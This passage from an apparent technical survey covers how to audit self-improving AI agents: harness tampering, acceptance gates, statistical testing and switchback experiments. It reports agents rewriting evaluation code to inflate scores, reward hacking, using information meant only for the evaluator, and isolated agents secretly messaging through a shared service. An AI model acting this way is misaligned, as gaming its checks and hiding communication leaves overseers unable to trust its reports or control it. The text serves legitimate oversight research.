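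*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like repair after a component is removed is often an opposing effect that was already active. Suppose one component adds 3 to the model's tendency to skip approval, and another always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, for a total of 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the tendency falls by 2 instead of 3. The second component seems to have compensated for the loss, but it is following the same rule as before. Across four models, 68 of the 81 directions examined responded linearly to the amount of signal removed, as this account predicts.

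Backups and counterweights need slightly different tests. Reducing a signal by a quarter, then by half, and then removing it completely shows whether the response changes in proportion to the amount removed. To find a backup, the auditor has to remove the main component and then test the others again.

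## Checking the edits a system makes to its own code

An auditor can read an edit to the harness because it is code, unlike a change in the weights. But the harness may also score the agent and select among its versions, so an edit can raise the score without making the agent better at its tasks. The agent may have an incentive to make such an edit, as the grid-world agent did, but a careless edit can have the same effect.

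Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, use the term "harness tampering" for edits such as two lines in a large, mostly harmless change that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect one before the harness saves it. They also apply the term to edits that break other rules, such as limits on what the agent may access, even if the score stays the same.

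### Locating and naming a suspect edit

Each audit covers everything that changed in one iteration, from one version of the harness to the next. An iteration can include many edits across several files, so a verdict on the whole iteration wouldn't show which edits to undo. The auditor has to find the responsible lines, then name the function they affect and the obligation they violate.

Wang and colleagues distinguish five functions, which they call functional roles. Execution code loads, configures and runs a version of the agent. Evaluation code turns its output into scores or judgements. Selection code decides which versions to keep. Recording code stores versions, results and decisions, and propagation code passes versions, records or memory to a later iteration. There are seven obligations:

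| Obligation | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion that someone draws from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record or output matches the event, value or decision it represents |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the procedure that governs it |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions, and the resources they reach, stay within the permitted limits |
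| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data keep their required identity and contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right producer, version, run and source |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present when a decision or handover depends on it |

An edit that replaces the saved accuracy violates representational fidelity in recording, and one that leaves out hard tasks before calculating the score would violate completeness in evaluation. An auditor should be able to apply both labels by comparing the code before and after the edit, without deciding what the model intended or whether the edit helped it.

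### Reverting the lines and scoring again

Reading the code gives the auditor a hypothesis about what an edit does. To test it, the auditor copies the new version, restores only the suspect lines to their earlier form, and runs both versions several times on the same tasks. Two scorers then mark the runs: the system's own, and an independent one that the system cannot write to. Let R be the system's own score and Q the independent score, with subscript 1 for the version with the suspect lines and 0 for the version without them. The amount by which the lines inflate the score is

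inflation = (R₁ − R₀) − (Q₁ − Q₀)

Suppose a coding agent's harness reports 74 percent with the lines the agent added and 62 percent without them, while an independent scorer gives 61 percent both times. The lines inflate the reported score by 12 points without improving the agent's performance. If the independent score had also risen by 12 points, the inflation would be zero and the lines would have made the agent better. The auditor needs all four scores because the two scorers' results may have differed before the edit, as they do here by one point.

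If other code depends on the suspect lines, removing them may break the harness, so the auditor can instead replace them with harmless code that does the same job. The comparison also depends on what the edited code does. For an edit to recording code, the auditor checks the saved values against the raw results, and for an edit to selection code, repeats the selection using the same scores.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks, let them edit the training and evaluation code, and recomputed each result with an untouched copy of the scorer. Even when control agents edited nothing, the two results differed in 7 of 120 runs with one language model and 4 of 120 with another. Atinafu and Cohen therefore treat a mismatch as inconclusive without other evidence, such as a changed evaluation file.

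Agents told only to improve the score tried to alter the evaluator in half of their runs. Scoring with an untouched copy of the evaluator reduced successful tampering to zero but increased the median running time by 25 to 31 percent. The rate of attempts may not apply to other agents, because the models were small and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt. The runs were also split equally between two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never.

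Reverting and rescoring can also miss a violation. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, had coding agents search for better designs for robots, mostly in simulation. One design gave a navigation agent information that only the evaluator should have had, and its success rate on the search tasks rose by 9 points. An independent scorer would confirm that gain, because the agent did reach more of its targets. The violation was the agent's access to that information, so finding it requires reading the code or testing the agent where the information doesn't exist.

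A gain can be misleading even if nobody has changed the scorer. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) reports that 73.8 percent of agents' optimisations on one set of GPU programs improved results on visible tests but not on held-out tests. The auditor should therefore run an independent scorer on the visible tasks to detect a changed scorer, and on held-out tasks to see whether the gain carries over.

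### How well language models find tampering

Rerunning a harness for every edit would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can find suspect lines by reading the code. Because real changes come without verified labels, they had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each of many recorded changes. The two edits in a pair have the same location and apparent purpose, but only one violates an obligation. The recorded changes came from three systems: AFlow; the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), whose coding agents rewrite their own code; and HyperAgents, which extends DGM by letting agents also rewrite the code that proposes edits.

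In the classification test, with 1,765 samples, the auditor received particular lines and had to say whether they were tampering. In the localisation test, with 1,801, it had to find the lines itself. These are the results for five of the ten auditors, in percent:

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampering edits located | Benign edits flagged | Role correct | Obligation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
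| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 9.4 | 53.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 | 49.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 74.9 | 6.3 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned for the task | 53.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 49.7 | 59.2 |

The last four columns come from the localisation test. Different models had the best classification accuracy and the best recall (the share of tampering edits located). Recall also means little by itself. The fine-tuned Qwen model located 83.4 percent of the tampering edits, but it flagged almost as large a share of the harmless ones.

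Naming the failure was much harder than finding it. The last two columns count missed edits as wrong, but even among the edits it located, Sol named the right role only about 57 percent of the time and the right obligation about 71 percent. Random guessing would get about 20 percent of roles and 14 percent of obligations right, so the labels carry some information, but an auditor who relies on a wrong label may run the wrong comparison.

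Sol wrote the tampering edits that it later had to find. Each is paired with a benign edit that Sol also wrote, so an auditor cannot use Sol's writing style to tell them apart. But Sol's examples of tampering may differ from tampering that occurs naturally. Claude Opus 5 did well on the test, so high scores are probably not limited to models related to Sol.

### Findings in released runs

Wang and colleagues then used Luna, which cost about 3 percent as much as Sol on the localisation test, to read the published records of five systems, one iteration at a time. The five were the three above, ADAS, which searches for agent designs written as code, and ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace and shared settings but doesn't evolve its own harness.

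| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Mean findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These figures count what a language model flagged while reading code. Reading code is not an intervention, so a flag doesn't establish that the edit changed a score or anything else.

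Some of the flags must also be wrong. Luna flagged 6.3 percent of the seeded benign edits. As an illustration, if an iteration contained ten independent benign edits and no tampering, the chance of at least one false flag would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

With only three benign edits, the chance would be about 18 percent, close to the whole rate found in AFlow. The true chance could be lower, because the seeded benign edits were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits don't resemble it. But Luna missed a quarter of the seeded tampering, so it may have missed real cases too.

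The share of flags that are correct depends on how common tampering is. About 92 percent of Luna's flags would be correct among the seeded edits, half of which are tampering. If only one edit in twenty were tampering, the same error rates would make fewer than four in ten flags correct.

ADAS's flag rate is hard to explain as scattered errors. If flags occurred at random, averaging 1.12 per iteration, about a third of iterations would have none, but only 15 percent had none. Some recurring feature of ADAS's edits probably triggers the flag. That feature may be a real violation or something harmless that Luna wrongly flags every time.

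Checking the flags by hand would help show how many are correct. Wang and colleagues manually inspected a sample of Luna's localisation predictions to see whether its performance on seeded edits carried over to natural ones, and people also checked part of the seeded dataset. The main paper gives no results for either check and refers readers to a supplement. Without knowing what share of the flags people confirmed, readers can use the rates more reliably to decide where to look for tampering than to estimate how often it happens.

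The same caution applies to the figures on kinds of tampering, because Luna named the right role for only about 54 percent of the seeded edits it located. Evaluation code accounted for 59 percent of the findings in HyperAgents, while execution code was the most common location in ADAS, at 42 percent.

### Following an edit through the lineage

A flagged edit matters less if the system soon abandoned the version that contained it. Lineage tracing shows which edits the final agent inherited. Wang and colleagues identified the best agent at each iteration by the system's own criterion, traced its ancestors back to the start, and counted the flagged edits that were still active. They couldn't do this for ADAS because its published records don't contain enough information to link each version to its parent.

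In DGM and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still active in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The systems with runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated few findings, and several of AFlow's final agents had none. Part of the difference may be due to run length, because a longer lineage has more chances to collect findings. Mistaken flags also persist, because later agents inherit the harmless code they point to.

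*HGM-Dual* (2026) describes a system that uses its lineage when proposing new edits. For each ancestor, the system records the edit, the functions that the edit added or used, and the change in performance. This record suggests which edits to test, but it can't separate the effects of edits made together.

An edit can reach the final agent because it was in the same version as a useful edit. In the robot study, the design AFlow selected for one navigation agent kept three edits and raised success on held-out tasks by 6.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues added each edit separately to the original agent, which changed success by +5.2, −0.2 and −3.6 points, so the search had kept an edit that appeared harmful by itself. The separate effects add up to only 1.4 points. The edits may work better together, or chance may explain some of the difference. To find out what an edit does in the selected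 agent, the auditor should remove it from there. Shah and Kathrotia similarly recommend turning off evolved modules one by one.

An edit to evaluation code does not necessarily affect the score used for selection. In the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the evaluation protocol and the rule for choosing parents fixed. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) likewise keeps its archive and its choice of parents out of the agent's control. A flagged edit in either system may have changed only the agent's internal checks.

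Old scores can keep a harmful edit in place even if nobody has tampered with them. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models make permission-checking programs more efficient, then added a new way for permission to lapse, which some of the optimised programs failed to detect. Choosing by the old scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although every affected archive contained a correct one. When fresh scores were used to choose from the same archives, all 48 chosen programs were correct on the original tests, though 6 were unsafe on independently written tests. Because the archives were identical, the old scores must have caused the unsafe choices in the 22 runs.

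The auditor can test whether a suspect edit affected the system's choice of version by restoring the archive as it was at the time, rescoring the chosen version without the suspect lines, and repeating the choice. Suppose that version scored 62 with the lines and scores 58 without them. If its closest rival scored 55, the system would have chosen it anyway. If the rival scored 60, the system chose it because of the lines. HyperAgents chooses parent versions partly at random, so the auditor would instead compare the probability of choosing that version with and without the lines.

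A single choice doesn't explain the final agent, because later edits may have mattered more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) traces a lineage of agents in which reward hacking (raising a measured score without achieving the intended goal) fell from 55 to 39 and then 32 percent of 38 held-out cases. The paper notes that these rates don't show which rewrites caused the drop. To test an edit, an auditor would have to start branches at the iteration where it was made, with and without the edit, and run the whole search forward several times from each.

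## Deciding whether a change should be kept

After testing an edit, most self-modifying systems automatically decide whether to keep, reject or undo it, using a rule in the harness called an acceptance gate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that the usual gate keeps any edit that raises the score on a small test set. Such a gate also keeps edits that raise the score only by chance.

### From a test to a decision

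Suppose the owner complains about the lost contract, and the mail agent proposes a standing rule that it must list any emails other than newsletters and wait for approval before deleting them. A careful decision about this rule takes five steps.

1. State the expected effect and its scope. The agent should skip approval less often for letters, invoices and contracts, and treat newsletters as before. Writing this down first keeps the auditor from choosing whichever result looks best afterwards.
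2. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks, restoring each one's saved state after every run.
3. Test for losses on tasks that used to succeed. The new agent might start asking about newsletters too, or stop halfway through a large mailbox.
4. Confirm the result on held-out tasks that played no part in writing or choosing the rule.
5. Record the decision, the evidence and the reason, and save the old version.

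The reason for a decision matters most when an edit is rejected. An edit that did harm should stay rejected, but one that failed only because the test was small may deserve a larger test.

Undoing an edit later is a separate decision and needs its own rollback test on the present agent.

### How many runs a decision needs

Suppose an edit raises a coding agent's success rate from 60 to 65 percent. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference where none exists, needs about this many independent runs of each version:

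n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent error rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Halving the improvement to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Thirty runs on each of 50 tasks would measure performance on those tasks precisely but reveal little about performance on others.

Pairing can reduce the number of tasks needed. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the auditor can ignore every task on which they get the same result. Suppose the new version alone succeeds on 10 percent of tasks and the old version alone on 5 percent. The improvement is still 5 points, but about 470 tasks are now enough. The reduction depends on how often the versions agree. If their results on a task were unrelated, they would disagree on 47 percent of tasks, and the auditor would need about 1,470 again.

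Testing many edits creates another problem. If a gate has a 5 percent chance of passing each useless edit, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A simple correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each of the twenty edits then has to pass at 0.25 percent, which keeps the overall chance of a false acceptance below 5 percent. In the unpaired example, this raises the number of runs needed per version from 1,470 to about 2,800. The auditor also has to know the number of tests in advance, which isn't possible if the system keeps editing itself indefinitely.

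The correction doesn't remove the bias from reusing tasks. Once a system has seen which edits score well on a test set, it can propose further edits that suit those tasks, and the scores then overestimate performance on new tasks.

### Tests that can stop at any time

An auditor who checks the results after every batch, and stops as soon as they look significant, will also accept too many useless edits. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often someone looks. ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, does this with an imaginary bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and looks only at tasks on which the two versions disagree. After each one, it updates the stake E:

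E → E × (1 + λ) if only the new version succeeded

E → E × (1 − λ) if only the old version succeeded

If the edit is useless, either result is equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. PACE keeps the edit as soon as the stake reaches that level and rejects it if the tasks run out first. With α at 5 percent and λ at 0.5, the stake has to reach 20, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins and one loss.

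ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using 40 questions to decide whether to keep each edit and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment where no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, while PACE kept fewer than one. Of the edits that greedy acceptance kept, 72 to 100 percent failed to raise accuracy on the 120 checking questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, but the largest lost nothing, so many of the "false" acceptances were useless rather than harmful.

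PACE keeps few changes partly because the test is small. If each of the 40 questions counts once, eight straight wins means an observed gain of at least 20 percentage points, so a 5-point improvement would almost never pass. When the experiment included one large improvement, worth about 57 points for the middle-sized model, PACE kept only that change. With a planted improvement of about 18 points, the average gain was 14 points.

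PACE limits the chance of error for each edit, but not for the whole run. If it tested 200 useless edits with a 5 percent error limit on each, it could accept up to ten of them on average. ZayxShawn argues that correcting across rounds is unnecessary and reports that one such correction missed the real improvement. Other gates control errors over the whole run, in two ways.

The stricter way limits the chance of accepting even one bad edit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, divide an allowance for error among the edits. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, which would have to prove that an edit helps before making it, whereas Wu and colleagues require only statistical evidence. Their schedule assumes a fixed number of tests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, removes that limit by giving the k-th test the share

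δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × log²(k + 1))

These shares add up to the total allowance δ₀ no matter how many tests follow. If δ₀ is 5 percent, the first test gets 3.1 percent, the second 0.6 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent. A bet with PACE's stakes would need 21 straight wins to pass the tenth test. Sengupta's gate also subtracts a penalty because an edit may change the situations the agent later meets, but the size of that penalty depends on an estimate that may be wrong.

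Sengupta tested the wider system on 52 software bugs. It solved four more bugs than a control with one strong model and five more with another, but each result came from a single run. Sengupta had also left out the harness-edit gate to save time, so the results don't show whether the gate works. Sengupta leaves open whether the error guarantee survives when the system generates its own edits and data.

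The other way limits the share of accepted edits that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this with a gate called TRUST, which becomes more lenient as it accepts more edits. Suppose each test may use up 1 percentage point of the allowed share of bad edits. The gate tests the first edit at 1 percent, but after four acceptances it can test the next at 5 percent, because one mistake among five accepted edits is a smaller share than one out of one. A language model can also give promising edits a larger part of the allowance, provided it does so before seeing their results.

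Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.59 percent of the edits accepted greedily failed to improve the agent, compared with 2.78 percent of those accepted by TRUST. Gao and colleagues also report higher final scores with TRUST than with the gates from PACE and *Statistical Gödel Machines*. TRUST requires stronger evidence from tasks used in earlier rounds, but its guarantee holds only if reuse inflates scores by no more than an amount chosen in advance. The operator can't observe this inflation directly.

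The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An owner can tolerate a few useless notes in an agent's memory if they are easy to remove. But if an edit lets the agent delete mail without approval, even one mistake may be unacceptable, because restoring the old rule won't recover a deleted contract.

### Losses on tasks that used to succeed

An edit can fix the failure that prompted it and break something else. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which the gains must outweigh the losses. Let Z be the share of attempts that fail now, L the rise in the overall success rate that comes from those failures, and D the average change, in either direction, where the agent now succeeds. Then

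overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

Suppose an agent fails 40 percent of the time and an edit repairs a fifth of those failures, so L is 8 points. If results on the other 60 percent of cases change by 10 points on average, the loss there is at most 0.6 × 10 = 6 points overall, and the net gain is at least 2 points. Cai and colleagues' Two-Gate requires a large enough L and a small enough D, with a margin for measurement error.

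This rule becomes too strict for a good agent because it counts every change as a possible loss. An agent that succeeds 97 percent of the time can gain at most 3 percentage points. If the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the successes, the possible loss is 4.85 points, so no edit can pass. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that subtracts only measured declines. It can accept some edits that the first rule rejects, but confirming an improvement still takes more work as the room for improvement shrinks.

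Sorting tasks into successes and failures after a single run can also mislead an auditor. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks. One run will put about 80 tasks in the "success" group and 20 in the "failure" group. If the same agent tries again, it will fail about 16 of the first group and pass about 16 of the second. An auditor who compared a new version with the original results would see apparent repairs and losses even if nothing had changed, so both versions need fresh runs.

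Three studies tested gates that check for losses. They differ in what the agent edits and in how much evidence they require:

| Gate | What the agent edits | Evidence | Condition for keeping the edit | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-bound rule from the theory of reliable self-evolution | Harness code | 48 tasks | Gain from failed tasks surely at least 5 points; average change on successful tasks surely at most 50 points | 2 of 288 |
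| Self-Healing Harness | Rules in its instructions | Up to 3 failed and 2 protected sessions, or 3 later sessions if replay is impossible | One failed session improves by 0.05, and no measured score falls by 0.05 | 1,244 of 2,306 |
| Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution | Lessons in memory | 8 tasks where the lesson should help, 16 designed to expose its limits, 16 already solved | Average gain of at least 3 points, failures on at most 5 percent of the limit tests, average loss of at most 1 point | 104 of 380 |

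To check the proposals their rule had rejected, Cai and colleagues ran the old and new agents three more times on 56 separate tasks from DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming problems. About a third of the 288 proposals appeared to meet the target, although only two had passed. They looked more closely at three rejected proposals with promising earlier results, and the new runs confirmed that one raised overall success by at least 5.56 points on those tasks. For that proposal, the original test had estimated a gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but the lower bound was 3.8, just short of the required 5.

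This shows that the gate rejected at least one good edit for lack of evidence. But we can't conclude that a third of the proposals were good, because the target allows large losses. An agent that fails 40 percent of the time could gain 5 points from failed tasks, lose up to 30 points elsewhere, and still meet the target.

### Collateral damage and its measurement

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules for themselves after failures, while a program outside the agent determines which rules are kept. Where possible, the program replays past sessions with the new rule. Replays led to 383 rejections. In 211 of these, the rule had improved the session that prompted it but lowered a score on something that used to work.

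A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. But some of those losses may be due to chance. Five sessions with five scores each give 25 opportunities for a score to fall. If each score had a 3 percent chance of falling by 0.05 by chance alone, and the scores were independent, a harmless rule would fail 53 percent of the time. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether repeated replays would give the same verdict. The gate can also miss real damage, since it checks at most two protected sessions.

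Agents with the Self-Healing Harness got higher average task scores than ordinary agents in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the 95 percent confidence intervals excluded zero. The study didn't include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the improvement may come from the rules rather than the gate. On one benchmark, replay was impossible, so the program relied on later sessions and rejected nothing.

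Rules that pass when tested separately may still do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on a benchmark of phone-app tasks, the advantage of the agent using the rules over the ordinary agent fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. This was the clearest of the five trends tested, but it could be chance after correction for multiple tests. An operator can check for such a decline by comparing the current agent with a much older version as well as the previous one.

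Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't adversarial. The agent can't use its tools to edit the gate, the scoring program or the saved sessions, but the design offers no defence against an agent that gets around those limits, stores instructions elsewhere, or writes a rule whose harm the scores don't capture. The gate therefore guards against mistakes, and an auditor who suspects tampering needs the independent scorer and code checks described earlier.

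### Trying to break a lesson

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires each lesson to state when it applies, what it changes, what result to expect and how to check that result. Its gate then searches for cases where the lesson goes wrong. If the mail agent has learned "delete old newsletters without asking", a test might include an invoice that looks like a newsletter. A lesson that helps but applies too broadly can have its conditions narrowed once, perhaps to senders the owner has already unsubscribed from.

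In one run, the gate didn't keep 276 candidate lessons, and it rejected 101 of these even though they had helped on the tasks they were meant for. Those 101 failed 22.8 percent of the limit tests on average, compared with 1.3 percent for the lessons that passed, partly because the gate chose lessons by their results on those tests. A more informative comparison is with a gate that had no limit tests. Without them, the share of harmful lessons among those kept rose from 3.6 to 10.6 percent, and success on a set of web tasks fell from 39.8 to 37.4 percent.

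Sixteen limit tests are few for a 5 percent threshold. One failure in 16 is 6.25 percent, so a lesson has to pass them all, but a lesson that fails 17 percent of such cases would still pass all 16 about one time in twenty. The reported average of 1.3 percent can't come from 16 tests under this rule, so that run presumably used more tests or counted failures differently. Tang and colleagues also describe a stricter version that uses confidence bounds and runs fresh tests after any narrowing, but it would need far more cases.

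### Better harness or more attempts?

Even a reliable gain may not come from a better harness. An evolving system tries a task many times and learns from the results, and an unchanged agent might do as well with the same number of attempts. If the unchanged agent solves a task 40 percent of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 78 percent of the time, and a program that can recognise a correct answer can then select it.

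Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using similar amounts of feedback and computation. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, harness evolution did no better than simple ways of using more computation on each task, and the evolved harnesses generalised poorly to held-out tasks. On interactive games, however, evolving a harness for each task beat the search baseline by 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11 percent on EdgeBench games. Evolution can therefore be worthwhile, but a harness built for one game may be useful only in that game.

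These findings bear on Self-Harness, the system that raised MiniMax M2.5's score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Zhang and colleagues report gains on both sets of tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including a rise from 44.4 to 85.0 percent for GLM-5 on AppWorld. Their gate rejects edits that lower the score on either set, so selection partly explains why neither set shows losses. Testing on a third set of tasks, and comparing the results with those of an unchanged agent given the same total budget, would give a better estimate of the edits' effect.

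A gain also doesn't show which ability produced it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates an agent's basic ability from its skill at writing useful edits and its ability to benefit from them. The study independently varies the model that does the tasks and the model that writes the edits. Suppose model A gains 10 points and model B gains 1, whichever of the two writes the edits. Then they write equally useful edits but A is better at using them, so giving B a better editor wouldn't be worth the effort.

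### WhyLab and the E-value

WhyLab, described in an anonymous 2026 preprint on Zenodo, is one of the few systems presented as a causal audit for self-improving agents. It has three parts. A drift index checks the stream of evaluation results for changes, a sensitivity filter rejects improvements that seem fragile, and a damping rule limits the size of each update.

The filter uses the E-value, a measure from epidemiology that has nothing to do with the bets in anytime-valid tests. It applies to an association between two things, such as opening a note and skipping approval, and shows how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain it away. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

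E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose the mail agent skips approval in 40 percent of logged sessions in which it opened a note and in 20 percent of the others. The risk ratio is 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. Hurried wording could account for the whole association if it were about 3.4 times as common in sessions with the note and also made skipping about 3.4 times as likely, but not if both ratios were only 3.

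This is useful when the auditor has only logs. It adds little when the auditor assigns the note to runs at random, because random assignment already rules out wording as a confounder. The remaining doubt is then mostly about chance, so the auditor needs more runs or a confidence interval.

Applied to randomised results, an E-value threshold only sets a minimum effect size for keeping a change. A threshold of 2 corresponds to a risk ratio of 4/3, so if an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, an edit would have to raise its success rate to at least 80 percent. An edit that raised it to 75 percent would fail the threshold, even if ten thousand runs had confirmed the improvement.

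WhyLab's test results are weak. WhyLab first reported that the filter reduced regressions by 44 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, then corrected this to 20.9 percent after a paired analysis of all 20 random seeds. The corrected reduction isn't significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.088), even before correcting for the six models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no regressions with the filter, but that test was too small to be reliable. The other four models showed no benefit or got worse, and accuracy fell on all six.

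With the same threshold, the filter rejected an average of 0.5 updates per run for one model and 13.75 for another. A later version of the preprint adjusts the threshold for each model, aiming for two rejections per run. The adjustment reduced the loss of accuracy on all four models retested and improved the results for regressions on three. GPT-4o-mini still had more regressions with the filter than without it. The adjusted threshold can go as low as 0.8, but an E-value, as usually defined, is never below 1, so at that setting the E-value part of the filter would reject nothing.

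## Causal inference while the system is running

An auditor can restore a saved copy of the mail agent after every run, so each run starts from the same state. Nobody can do this with the agent sorting the owner's real mail. It keeps what it learns, its owner reacts to what it does, and a deleted contract stays deleted. But a saved copy can't show what an edit does over months of use, because it isn't exposed to the new habits and kinds of mail that the edit brings about. To measure those long-term effects, the auditor has to study the working agent while other things change along with the edit.

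### Effects that outlast the edit

A simple live experiment repeatedly turns the edit on for the whole system in some weeks and off in others. Hu and Wager (2022) call this design a switchback in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*. The schedule should be random so that the "on" weeks don't all fall in a busy season.

Suppose a coding agent completes 60 percent of its tasks without an edit and 70 percent with it. When the auditor turns the edit off, the notes that the agent wrote under it stay in memory. If these notes preserve 68 percent of the effect, the share that Tallam measured after restoring a self-description, the agent completes 66.8 percent of its tasks in the "off" weeks. The on-off difference is then

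70 − 66.8 = 10 × (1 − 0.68) = 3.2 points

The edit added 10 points, but the experiment shows only 3.2. That correctly estimates what the owner would lose by turning the edit off now, which is a different estimand from the edit's full effect. To recover the full effect, the auditor must know how much of it persists after the edit is turned off. Here 68 percent persists, so the auditor divides 3.2 by 0.32 to get 10. The same 3.2 points would mean a full effect of 6.4 points if half persisted, and 16 points if 80 percent did.

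To look for carryover, the auditor can compare "off" weeks that follow an "on" week with those that follow another "off" week. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops a formal test for carryover, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of experiments to find how long it lasts. Comparing weeks this way could miss the effect of a permanent note, because the note would raise the measured outcome by the same amount in every "off" week after the first "on" week. The auditor would see the effect only by comparing those weeks with the period before the experiment, when other conditions may also have been different.

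If the leftover effect fades, the auditor can discard the start of each period, known as the burn-in. Suppose 6.8 points remain on the first day after a switch and the effect halves every day. It then averages 1.9 points over a seven-day "off" period, which reduces the on-off difference to 8.1 points. Discarding the first three days raises the difference to 9.6. Hu and Wager prove a more general result for systems in which the influence of the past shrinks at a steady rate. In a standard switchback, halving the error requires an experiment about eight times as long, compared with four times without carryover. Burn-in periods bring that figure close to four.

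Notes in a file don't fade by themselves, so a burn-in may not remove their effect. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists significant carryover and rapid change in the system among the cases where switchbacks may be unsuitable, and a self-modifying agent can have both. The auditor could restore the pre-edit memory at every switch to "off", but the owner would lose whatever else the agent had learned since then. If there are many similar agents, it's better to give some of them the edit for the whole experiment and withhold it from the rest.

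Switchbacks can also provide limited evidence even with thousands of tasks, because those tasks may share only a few independent assignments of the edit. Six weeks, three "on" and three "off", allow 20 possible schedules. Even if the edit had no effect, the agent would do better in every "on" week than in any "off" week one time in 20 by chance. Ten weeks, split equally, allow 252 schedules. The tests in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* also require that the system not respond to a switch before it happens. An agent that could read the schedule might save useful notes ahead of an "off" week, so the auditor should hide the schedule from the agent.

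### Agents that share what they learn

Suppose a company gives each employee a mail agent, and all the agents on a team share one memory. The auditor gives half of each team's agents an edit that lowers their skip rate from 40 to 20 percent. The edited agents save lessons about asking first, and the other agents read them, which lowers the other agents' skip rate to 28 percent. The measured difference between the two groups is then 8 points instead of 20. Statisticians call it interference when one case's treatment affects another case's outcome.

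Assigning the edit to whole teams keeps the lessons on one side of the comparison. This costs precision, because agents on the same team resemble one another. If each team has m agents and the correlation between teammates' results is ρ, then n agents are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 40 teams of 20 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the 800 agents count as about 276.

To test for interference, the auditor can give the edit to a quarter of the agents on some teams and three quarters on others, then compare the agents without the edit across the two kinds of team. If their behaviour differs, the edit is reaching them through their teammates. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes related designs that randomise over several dimensions at once, such as users and time, to detect such spillover.

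Group assignment works only if the auditor knows which agents share information. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, reports more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. An auditor who compared two versions of these agents by assigning each agent to a version individually would have wrongly treated their results as independent.

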